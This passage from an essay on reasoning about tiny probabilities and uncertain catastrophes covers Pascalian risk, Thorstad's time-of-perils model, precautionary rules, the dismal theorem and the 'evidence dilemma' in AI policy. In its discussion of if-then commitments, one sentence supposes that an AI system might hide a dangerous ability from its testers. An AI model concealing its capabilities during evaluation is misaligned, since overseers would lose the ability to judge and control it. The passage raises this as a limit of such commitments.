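If every operator used Buffon's threshold, none would see a reason to fire, and the asteroid would hit. They could avoid this by considering what they can achieve together. Kosonen replies that people who work on existential risk can then do the same, so the threshold no longer gives them a reason to stop.

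### Discounting estimates with little support

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more gradual discount in 2011. He argued that the weaker the evidence behind an estimate of the good a project would do, the further we should move the estimate towards what we would have expected before seeing it.

Suppose that projects of a certain cost typically save one life, with a standard deviation of one, meaning that most save between zero and two. If both the range of projects and the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve, the revised estimate is:

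expected + (claimed − expected) × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation among projects and e is the standard error of the new estimate. A careful study claims that one project saves 10 lives, with a standard error of one:

1 + (10 − 1) × 1/(1 + 1) = 5.5 lives

A speculative calculation claims that another project saves 1,000 lives, but the standard error is also 1,000:

1 + (1,000 − 1) × 1/(1 + 1,000,000) ≈ 1.001 lives

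The project with the far larger claim now looks much worse. If the uncertainty grows with the size of the promise, a mugger gains nothing by promising more, so this method needs no threshold.

The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes it seem extremely unlikely that a project could save 1,000 lives before anyone has examined it. If a few projects do vastly more good than the rest, the discount should be much smaller. A typical charity is also a doubtful starting point for judging a programme to prevent pandemics, because even a modest success could save millions. Karnofsky's method is most useful as a reason to look for better evidence before acting on a large claim, but it doesn't justify ignoring a well-supported risk, such as the 3.1% chance of an impact by 2024 YR4.

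### Is extinction a Pascalian risk?

Critics often compare concern about extinction from AI to Pascal's wager. One reply, which circulated in 2026, is that the comparison confuses small probabilities with tiny ones. People who work on AI safety commonly put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and many who are less worried put it near 1%. People routinely plan around 1% chances, such as when they buy insurance or decide whether to have an operation. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which is important even without counting future generations.

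This is a good answer to anyone who calls the danger itself Pascalian. But critics may mean the probability of a future with an astronomical number of people. The claim that preventing extinction is worth more than everything else governments and charities do usually relies on such a future, and its chance may be tiny. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that the far future takes priority even for people who ignore tiny probabilities, because the expected number of future people is large enough without space settlement or digital minds.

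The chance that one person's contribution prevents extinction may also be tiny. In her doctoral thesis, Kosonen used figures from the debate to calculate that a $4,000 donation would have a 1 in 125 trillion chance of preventing extinction by a pandemic within a century. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, that is about $60 million for each expected life saved, while bednets can save a life for a few thousand dollars. The donation can be as cost-effective as bednets only if future generations count for a great deal.

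Shulman and Thornley's figures are much more favourable. If $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and the reduction is divided equally, each $4,000 has a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing extinction. That is about $50,000 per expected life saved worldwide. The chance is tiny on both estimates, but the gap between them shows how uncertain one person's influence is, even though Shulman and Thornley's programme covers more hazards and assumes a government that can act on a large scale.

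An action is not foolish just because it has a tiny chance of making a difference. Kokotajlo (2018) points out in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a rule that undermines the case for protecting the far future without also undermining the case for wearing a seat belt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. He also thinks it naive to put preventing extinction before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. Voting is the closest comparison, because one vote rarely decides an election but millions of votes together always do. If a large group can lower the risk by an ordinary amount, its members still have to decide how much each should contribute.

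### When a high risk makes the future smaller

If only people now alive count, reducing the risk of extinction is more valuable when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by a tenth saves 160 million expected lives if it starts at 20%, and 1.6 million if it starts at 0.2%. But Thorstad shows in *High Risk, Low Reward* that, contrary to the usual assumption, this may be false when the argument depends on the long future, because a humanity that faces a high risk in every century probably won't have one.

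His simplest model gives each century of human life a constant value v and assumes a constant risk r of extinction per century. The expected value of the future is:

v × (1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999. Now suppose that someone can halve the risk in this century only. Surviving this century is worth v/r, which includes the century itself and everything after it. At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries, and halving the risk raises the chance of getting them by 10 percentage points:

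0.10 × 5v = 0.5v

At a risk of 2%, survival is worth 50 centuries, but halving the risk raises the chance by only one point:

0.01 × 50v = 0.5v

The larger future and the smaller reduction cancel out exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, which is a lot but far less than in Bostrom's calculation. If the model instead assumes that each century is worth more than the last, the same proportional cut in risk is worth less when risk is high. For example, if successive centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a constant risk of 20% and 50v at 0.2%.

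The best way to avoid this conclusion is to argue for what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, the view that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table, from *High risk, low reward*, shows how many centuries of human life it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth if this hypothesis is true and the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

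| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing the risk of extinction now has high value only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterward is close to zero. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death each day for a weekend with someone who faces it each day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and has more reason to enjoy the time left.

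Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology might make the future worse. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser, but they do not explain how wisdom would lower the risk so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer, just as they have spent more on reducing pollution. Thorstad answers that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the worst hazards come from technology, and that safety measures can be dangerous too. For example, a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by controlling other risks.

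The possibility that humanity could become almost completely safe from extinction can matter even if it is improbable. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to a related paper by Thorstad, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10% chance that such safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity would survive long enough to reach it. These odds make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable than if reaching safety were certain, but the expected value is still astronomical.

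The same thing happens with Thorstad's own figures. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk will stay at 20% for ever, and gives a 10% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%:

(0.9 × 0.1v) + (0.1 × 160v) ≈ 16v

Nearly all the value comes from the future that this person considers unlikely. The reply succeeds if there is evidence for the 10%, though Thorstad disputes that anyone may assume it. Without that evidence, the case for reducing a high risk today depends mainly on the people now alive and the next few generations.

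## What should one do when no probability can be trusted?

Thorstad's calculations and the replies to them all need a probability, even if it is only someone's 10% confidence in a safer future. For some hazards, experts can offer a rough range at best. Suppose that a government has to decide whether to allow a new technology. If nothing goes wrong, the technology is worth +10, in whatever units the government uses to measure welfare. If it causes a catastrophe, the result is −10,000. A ban leaves things as they are, which counts as 0. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is:

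10 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p = 10 − 10,010p

This is zero when p is about 0.1%, so the government should go ahead if p is lower and ban the technology if it is higher. But suppose the experts can only say that p is between 0.001% and 10%. Going ahead is worth 9.9 at one end of the range and −991 at the other, so the calculation doesn't determine whether to go ahead.

The government could use the midpoint of the range, but the midpoint depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale it is about 5%, which favours a ban. On a logarithmic scale it is 0.1%, almost exactly the break-even point. The old rule of treating unknown probabilities as equal has the same problem, and Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the rule "essentially arbitrary".

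Officials sometimes leave out a risk because nobody can quantify it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave this reason for refusing to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements (Farber 2011, *Uncertainty*). In practice, leaving the risk out treats its probability as zero, which nobody could justify either.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative. Philosophers usually analyse it as a rule that if an activity threatens a harm of a certain seriousness, and the evidence for the threat reaches a certain level, then someone should take a certain precaution. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats the harm, the level of evidence and the precaution as adjustable. One version would ban any activity that could cause irreversible harm. A milder one would replace an activity with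 a feasible alternative once there is some scientific evidence that the activity will cause such harm.

The two most quoted wordings fill in the parts differently.

| | Rio Declaration (1992) | Wingspread Statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed on it | Governments at a United Nations conference | About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists |
| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to human health or the environment |
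| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Remedy | No postponing of cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, with no mention of cost |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

Under the Rio wording, the government in the example can't reject a ban just because p is uncertain, but it doesn't have to impose one. Under the Wingspread wording, the developers have to show that the technology is safe, which they can't do while p might be 10%.

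Critics say that every version of the precautionary principle is either trivial or incoherent. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that a strong version is incoherent and "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A pesticide may harm wildlife and people, but banning pesticides in poor countries may help malaria spread, as *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) notes. A strong principle would forbid both the pesticide and the ban. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign and look at one danger at a time.

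Defenders have tried several replies. One is to set a threshold that excludes far-fetched threats, but Steel points out that this is of limited help because the side effects of a precaution may pass the threshold too. Per Sandin suggested that a precaution is always against some particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible harm in this way, and doing so seems to be the habit that Sunstein complains about.

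Steel's own reply relies on proportionality, which requires a precaution to match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides this into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of the precautions that pass that test. If a total ban on a pesticide would probably cause many deaths from malaria, the ban fails the consistency test, and the regulator must look for a milder measure, such as allowing the pesticide only inside homes.

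This removes the contradiction, but when there is some evidence of catastrophe on both sides, no precaution will pass until the regulator asks for stronger evidence. The decision then depends on which danger is better supported, so the regulator ends up comparing how plausible the two dangers are, much as in Hansson's test of alternative effects.

Critics call weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as Rio's, trivial because hardly anyone openly demands complete certainty before acting. Steel answers with what he calls the meta-precautionary principle, that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. This excludes any decision rule that leaves people unable to act until the science is settled, such as a cost-benefit analysis that counts only risks with known probabilities, though it doesn't select a policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's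 practice would fail this test, so the weak version is not trivial. Hopster similarly prefers cost-benefit analysis when the probabilities and outcomes are clear, and precaution when they are unclear but the danger is a real possibility.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner based his 2006 version of the precautionary principle on it. In his opening example, which Sunstein quotes, one option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second option is clearly wiser.

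As a general rule, though, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin gives up the chance of 15 to avoid ending up with 5 instead of 6. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice:

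1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The decision-makers care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The government's choice meets these conditions if the +10 is a slightly better cosmetic, but fails the second if it is a cure for cancer. Steel and Sunstein both object that the conditions leave only easy cases, in which nearly any sensible rule would give the same answer. Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions, because the cost of cutting emissions is large but manageable. Sunstein finds it implausible that people should care little about that cost, since higher energy prices could increase poverty and unemployment.

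Minimax regret gives more weight to missed benefits. The regret of an outcome is how much worse it is than the best outcome another choice would have produced in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Value if safe | Value if catastrophic | Regret if safe | Regret if catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +10 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
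| Ban | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A ban has the better worst outcome, 0 against −10,000, and the smaller maximum regret, 10 against 10,000. Both rules therefore favour it.

They don't always agree. In an example by Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and people could add an iron compound that might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

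| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Minimax regret selects adding iron, because that can turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 7 worse than adding iron. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule, since precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it counts forgone benefits.

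Both rules become unreliable when abstaining from a technology carries its own catastrophic risk, for example if the technology might be the only thing that could stop a future pandemic.

| | No catastrophe either way | Going ahead causes one | The ban leads to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +10 | −10,000 | +10 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |

The worst outcomes are now equal, so maximin ranks the two options equally. If the pandemic were slightly less bad, at −9,999, maximin would favour the ban even if the pandemic were a thousand times more likely than a disaster caused by the technology. The largest regret is 10,000 for going ahead and 10,010 for the ban, so minimax regret favours the technology, but only because of its ordinary benefit of 10, and it would be strange for so small a benefit to decide between two catastrophes.

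Going ahead has the higher expected value unless its risk exceeds the risk from a ban by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The government may not know either probability, but it may have some evidence about which is larger, and neither maximin nor minimax regret uses that evidence.

### How far Sunstein accepts precaution

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but defends a narrower one in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under this Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, it makes sense to take special precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive in a few circumstances.

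One reason for this caution is that a society faces many hazards at once. Sunstein imagines one that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser disasters, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on guarding against the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for disasters that are very likely to happen.

Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by preventing it. People can often answer both questions without probabilities. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst would lose $10 million, a ban makes little sense. If the worst case is a catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein finds strong protective measures reasonable, and he accepts that people will sometimes take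 too many. His view is close to Gardiner's, differing mainly in that he allows for costly precautions and says no simple rule can settle the hardest cases.

### Using a range of probabilities

Even a wide range of probabilities contains some information, which maximin discards. Decision theorists can instead represent uncertain beliefs with a set of probabilities, all compatible with the evidence. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this approach, in which people decide pessimistically because they lack precise probabilities, from caution about risks whose probabilities they know.

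The table applies four rules to the original example, in which a ban is harmless. It compares the wide range with a narrower one that scientists might reach after further research.

| Rule | Method | p from 0.001% to 10% | p from 0.001% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Compare the worst outcomes | Ban | Ban |
| Gamma-maximin | Compare the lowest expected values in the range | Ban | Go ahead |
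| Hurwicz rule, applied to expected values | Take a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values | Go ahead only if the lowest gets less than about 1% of the weight | Go ahead |
| E-admissibility | Allow any option that is best for some probability in the range | Either | Go ahead |

Gamma-maximin is cautious but responds to evidence. The lowest expected value of going ahead is −991 with the wide range and about 9 with the narrow range, compared with 0 for a ban. Its weakness is that the result depends only on the upper end of the range. Under this rule, the government should ban the technology whenever that end is above 0.1%, even if 99 experts put p at 0.001% and one puts it at 10%. Someone has to decide whose estimates belong in the range, and that decision may matter more than the choice of rule.

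The Hurwicz rule lets people choose how pessimistic to be but doesn't specify the right level of pessimism. E-admissibility avoids that choice, but with the wide range of probabilities, it permits both options.

Buchak defends a form of caution that does use exact probabilities. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, holds that reasonable people may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In one version, they count an improvement on the worst outcome by the square of its probability. Going ahead improves on −10,000 by 10,010 with a probability of 1 − p, so its value is:

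−10,000 + (1 − p)² × 10,010

This is zero when p is about 0.05%, half the original break-even point. The cost of precautions still matters, because a large enough benefit can outweigh the danger. Buchak adds that when we decide for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. That applies to future generations, whom we cannot ask. But in this example, squaring changes the break-even point by a factor of two, while the experts' range for p spans a factor of 10,000. Narrowing that range would usually be more useful than debating how cautious to be.

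Some precautionary rules compare options only by their probability of catastrophe. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that such rules conflict with basic principles of rational choice, and Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends the result to cases in which people can't compare every probability or every value. Suppose two technologies each have a 1% chance of causing extinction. If they don't cause it, the first will probably make the world rich and the second will probably make it poor. Under a rule based only on the chance of extinction, the two are equally good, though the first is plainly better. Breaking ties on other grounds would fix this case, but Stewart proves a similar conflict for a version of the rule that doesn't apply to ties.

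### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about extreme outcomes could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Rendall (2017) reports in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* that Weitzman's 2009 review of 22 climate studies found a small but significant chance of 10 or even 20 degrees of warming. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns fat tails, in which probabilities fall too slowly as outcomes get worse.

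Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of 100 has a probability of 1 in 100, and so on. Each possible loss adds the same amount to the expected loss:

(10 × 1/10) + (100 × 1/100) + (1,000 × 1/1,000) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total grows without limit, so no finite precaution would be too expensive. If the probabilities instead fell a hundredfold with each step, to 1 in 1,000 and then 1 in 100,000, the total would be only about 1.1. People have almost no data on extreme warming, so they can't easily tell which pattern is correct. Weitzman thought this lack of data itself makes the tail fat, because someone who doesn't know how widely outcomes vary has to allow for very large deviations.

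William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that a catastrophe on this scale would require several unlikely conditions at once: the climate would have to be extremely sensitive, the damage extremely high, and scientists and governments extremely complacent as the danger signs mounted. He also objected that the theorem would apply to far too many hazards and leave people to "drown in a sea of anxiety".

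The theorem also holds only if losses have no upper limit. If the worst possible loss in the example were a million, the expected loss would be 6. If losses could be truly infinite, the theorem would be as poor a guide as Pascal's wager, since cutting emissions could also conceivably end in disaster, through a depression and a nuclear war. Rendall thinks Weitzman meant losses that are enormous but finite. On that reading, people still have to compare probabilities, and there is much better evidence that high emissions are dangerous than that cutting them is.

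A more modest point of Weitzman's survives these objections. Suppose one adviser says that a house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down in a year, and another says 1 in 1,000. In Rendall's version, the owner thinks the first adviser has a 60% chance of being right, and would value full compensation at $500,000:

(0.6 × 1/10,000 + 0.4 × 1/1,000) × $500,000 = $230

Insurance at $200 a year is therefore worth buying, even though it would be worth only $50 if the more credible adviser were right. As with argument failure, most of the expected loss comes from the estimate that is less likely to be right.

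### When to wait for evidence

Since so much depends on the range, it may be best to put off the decision until scientists know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an option people can reverse has extra value if they expect to learn something useful later. Economists call this quasi-option value. For example, a government can preserve a rainforest now and still cut it down in ten years, but it can't restore the forest after cutting it down.

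Suppose that in the original example there is a 99.5% chance that p is 0.001% and a 0.5% chance that it is 10%, and that five years of research would reveal which. Going ahead now is worth:

(0.995 × 9.9) − (0.005 × 991) ≈ 4.9

This is better than a permanent ban. But if the government waits, it can go ahead only if the research shows that p is low:

0.995 × 9.9 ≈ 9.85

Waiting is worth about twice as much as going ahead immediately, so it is better unless the delay would destroy about half the technology's benefits. Sunstein builds this reasoning into an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators pay to keep the ability to prevent a harm later. His *Irreversibility* (2010) distinguishes this loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique, and extinction would be irreversible in both senses.

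Irreversibility can also be a reason to act at once. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government loses options while it waits for better climate science. Waiting also achieves little if nobody can safely get the evidence, for example on whether a living mirror bacterium would survive outdoors.

AI policy has both problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applies this dilemma to loss of control over AI. If the danger is substantial, preventing it will take a lot of technical work in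 advance. But preparation has costs, and the danger may never materialise.

The dispute is over how much evidence governments should require before regulating AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published an article titled *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect hazards that are new or hard to study, because these will rarely meet it, however dangerous they are. They want the first AI regulations to help people find and study the risks.

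Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who favour evidence-based policy, take a similar position on this point. They argued in *Science* in 2025 that evidence should shape policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also quotes the evidence dilemma. So there is broad agreement on measures such as making companies report incidents and disclose test results. These are much less burdensome than a ban, and governments can repeal them. They are especially useful because companies hold much of the evidence and have a financial interest in how it looks. But they don't settle how strong the evidence must be before governments restrict AI itself.

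One option is to agree in advance on which signs would trigger which measures. Astronomers already do this. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a formal notice when an asteroid more than about ten metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, and it did so for 2024 YR4 in January 2025. Holden Karnofsky has proposed similar "if-then commitments" for AI. For example, a company might promise that if tests show its system could help an amateur build a biological weapon, it will not release the system without specified safeguards.

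People who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what evidence would change their minds, and promise to act if it appears. They can bargain more fairly before anyone knows who will bear the burden. This works only if the evidence is visible early enough to act on. An asteroid's orbit gives years of warning, but an AI system might hide a dangerous ability from its testers. People may also move the threshold for acting once the evidence reaches it, because that is when the promise becomes hard to keep.

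### Treating the possible as certain

Some writers recommend acting as though an uncertain catastrophe were sure to happen. Jon Elster, whom Sunstein quotes on nuclear power, thought it rational under uncertainty "to act as if the worst that can happen is bound to happen". He meant this for choices where the best possible outcome is equally good under every option. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that people should treat a plausible violation of human rights as certain, however unlikely it is, provided they have another option without that danger. Both proposals assume that there is a safe alternative with acceptable drawbacks.

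Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine" had no such limit. According to Ron Suskind's 2006 book of that name, Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in its response.

The doctrine changes the decision only when the expected value of taking the risk is positive. In the government's example, the possible loss is so large that a 1% chance of it already gives going ahead an expected value of about −90, which justifies a ban without the doctrine. If the possible loss were 500 instead of 10,000, going ahead with a 1% risk would have an expected value of 4.9, but treating the loss as certain would make it −500. A country that applied the doctrine to 100 separate threats of this kind would prepare for 100 disasters when it should expect one on average.

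Sunstein's objection also applies to the doctrine, because a drastic response usually has at least a 1% chance of causing a disaster itself. Someone who treats that disaster as certain too has to reject the response. Steel uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate his consistency requirement. Under that requirement, the precautionary principle could not justify the war if every version that recommended the war also counted against it.

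The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who drew on Jonas, had a different reason for treating a catastrophe as certain. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argued that people often fail to prevent disasters, even when they have the evidence, because a disaster doesn't seem real to them until it happens. His remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", is to think of the catastrophe as already fixed in the future, so that people take it seriously enough to prevent it.

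The obvious objection is that a catastrophe people succeed in preventing was never fixed. Dupuy answered that some uncertainty has to remain, so that the catastrophe is humanity's fate but may still fail to occur. Thinking this way may motivate people who have the evidence but can't bring themselves to act on it. It is much less useful for choosing a policy. Precautions are a waste of money if the catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, and if it will happen unless people act, they still need to know which actions would make it less likely, and by how much.

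## Does this way of reasoning license speculation?

Dupuy advised people to think of a possible catastrophe as already fixed in the future. Critics suspect that many people who write about remote dangers do this without noticing. They also complain that such writers draw attention away from present harms, make up their probabilities and spread fear. A good answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

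### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised a habit among philosophers writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, which he called "foreshortening the conditional". They would begin a sentence with a technology that might one day exist and end it with a consequence that needed attention now. The "if" was lost along the way, and readers debated an imagined future as though it had arrived.

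One of his examples is the hope of living for ever. If scientists could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. That is a fair question about an imaginary situation. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts the research will succeed is already complicit in murder, so everyone has a duty to support it, however remote its chances.

Extrapolating a trend is another way to lose the "if". In 2002, paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain–computer interface at 2 bits a minute. By 2006 they had reached 40 bits, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at a similar rate of progress, such devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. The figures support almost any forecast, depending on what "similar" means:

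Same increase every year: 40 + (14 × 9.5) = 173 bits, or about 22 letters a minute

Same multiplication every four years: 40 × 20^3.5 ≈ 1.4 million bits, or about 180,000 letters a minute

In 2023, two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. The faster rate is about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast date was too early, but Nordmann had doubted that researchers were even on a path towards speech-like communication. He could reply that the implants decode attempts to speak and cannot read thoughts. Still, a bad argument for a prediction is not evidence that the prediction is false.

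Nordmann thought many of these slides came from confusing physical possibility with technical possibility, which covers only what people can build. Someone who has shown only that a hazard is consistent with physics still has to explain how it could come about.

Nordmann saw a related error in a 2006 argument by Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann took this to mean that people must take seriously anything they cannot be sure is impossible. That principle would allow every mere possibility argument that Hansson's tests are meant to exclude. But Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, and AI has since advanced so far that Nordmann's description of it as "incredible"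 no longer fits.

Nordmann did accept warnings about global warming. People had first confirmed that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and had then looked for ways to slow it rather than debating the ethics of life under water. This suggests that his real objection is to skipping the evidence. A new technology may have no trend to check, and in that case he recommends examining the goals of research that already has funding. The warning about mirror bacteria meets that standard, because laboratories were already working on the parts of a mirror cell.

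### Is speculation a red herring?

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation was a red herring, and that people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, whether or not it is current or likely. King, Whitaker and Jones mostly side with Nordmann, but they give a careful account of her argument in *Speculative Ethics*. Some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very beneficial. To avoid the harmful ones and pursue the beneficial ones, people must first work out which are which, and so must think about them while they are still speculative. If ethicists waited for each technology to arrive, they could only deal with problems that scientists had already created.

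King and colleagues object that this argument would require ethicists to examine every possible future, of which there are infinitely many, because nobody can tell which possibilities deserve attention without first examining them. Roache agrees that some are too unlikely to be worth the time, so the dispute is about how to choose which ones to examine. Her examples show how hard that choice is.

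One of them is the lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, which she offers as evidence that people take very unlikely dangers seriously. King and colleagues answer that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, not that they were right. But physicists also took it seriously enough to look for surviving white dwarfs, and their search gave much better reasons for confidence than refusing to speculate would have.

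Roache also imagines a child trapped in a cave, whom rescuers will probably not find alive. Most people would want them to try anyway. King and colleagues change the example so that several children are trapped in different caves and there are too few rescuers. Then it is reasonable to start with the cave where the chance of success is best. Their version is closer to the situation of a government facing many hazards, though a cave with a hundred children might still come first despite poor odds.

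Roache's best example is bacteria that resist every antibiotic. She treats this as a future problem, since doctors still have drugs that work. King and colleagues point out that resistant bacteria are already killing people, so someone who cared only about current problems would work on resistance too. They concede, however, that preparing for total resistance would be right even if nobody had yet died of it, which supports most of Roache's case. A danger should not be dismissed just because it is speculative, but we also need more than its size to choose it over others, because anyone can imagine a larger one. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation more modestly, as a way to raise questions about a technology that nobody would otherwise ask.

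### Taking a vision of the future apart

Grunwald, a German philosopher who studies technology assessment, accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about new technologies, provided that people make clear what they know and what they are assuming. He calls the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, because it cannot tell anyone what to do.

The method is to take a vision of the future apart and ask what supports each piece. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald* lists four kinds of component, which are easy to find in a story about an escaped mirror bacterium:

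- Some of it is present knowledge, such as the finding that mirror DNA lasts much longer than ordinary DNA in pond water.
- Some of it is an estimate that present knowledge can justify, such as the view that biologists could build a mirror cell within 10 to 30 years.
- Some of it assumes that other things will carry on as usual, for example that laboratories will keep getting better at making mirror molecules.
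- The rest consists of assumptions that the writer has simply made, such as that the organism will find enough food wherever it lands.

A story may contain a lot of good science and still depend on one assumption of the last kind. Researchers who identify that assumption also learn what to study.

In *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, Grunwald judges forecasts by their justification because nobody can know in advance how reliable a forecast is. A statement about its reliability would be another forecast. A fortune-teller may turn out to be right, but others can only believe or disbelieve her. If a forecaster gives reasons, people who disagree can examine them and use the ones that hold up in a shared decision. This standard is usefully demanding, but it cannot guarantee that the better-justified forecast will come true.

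It also helps to ask who is promoting the vision. *From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) describes how supporters of nanotechnology exaggerated its promise because they were competing for money. They could tell investors it was brand new and tell a worried public it was nothing unusual. People who warn of disaster may have similar incentives, since they also compete for grants and readers. Such incentives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't refute it.

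### Scarce attention

Even a carefully stated speculation takes up time that people could have spent on something else. Nordmann and Rip (2009) made "a plea for less speculation" for this reason in *Mind the gap revisited*. Other writers had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the other problems ethicists could be working on. Ethicists were debating the privacy of people whose thoughts a machine might one day read, but paid little attention to deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even personalities. A frightening vision can also cast suspicion on useful research in the same field, as the idea of self-copying machines turning into "grey goo" did for nanotechnology.

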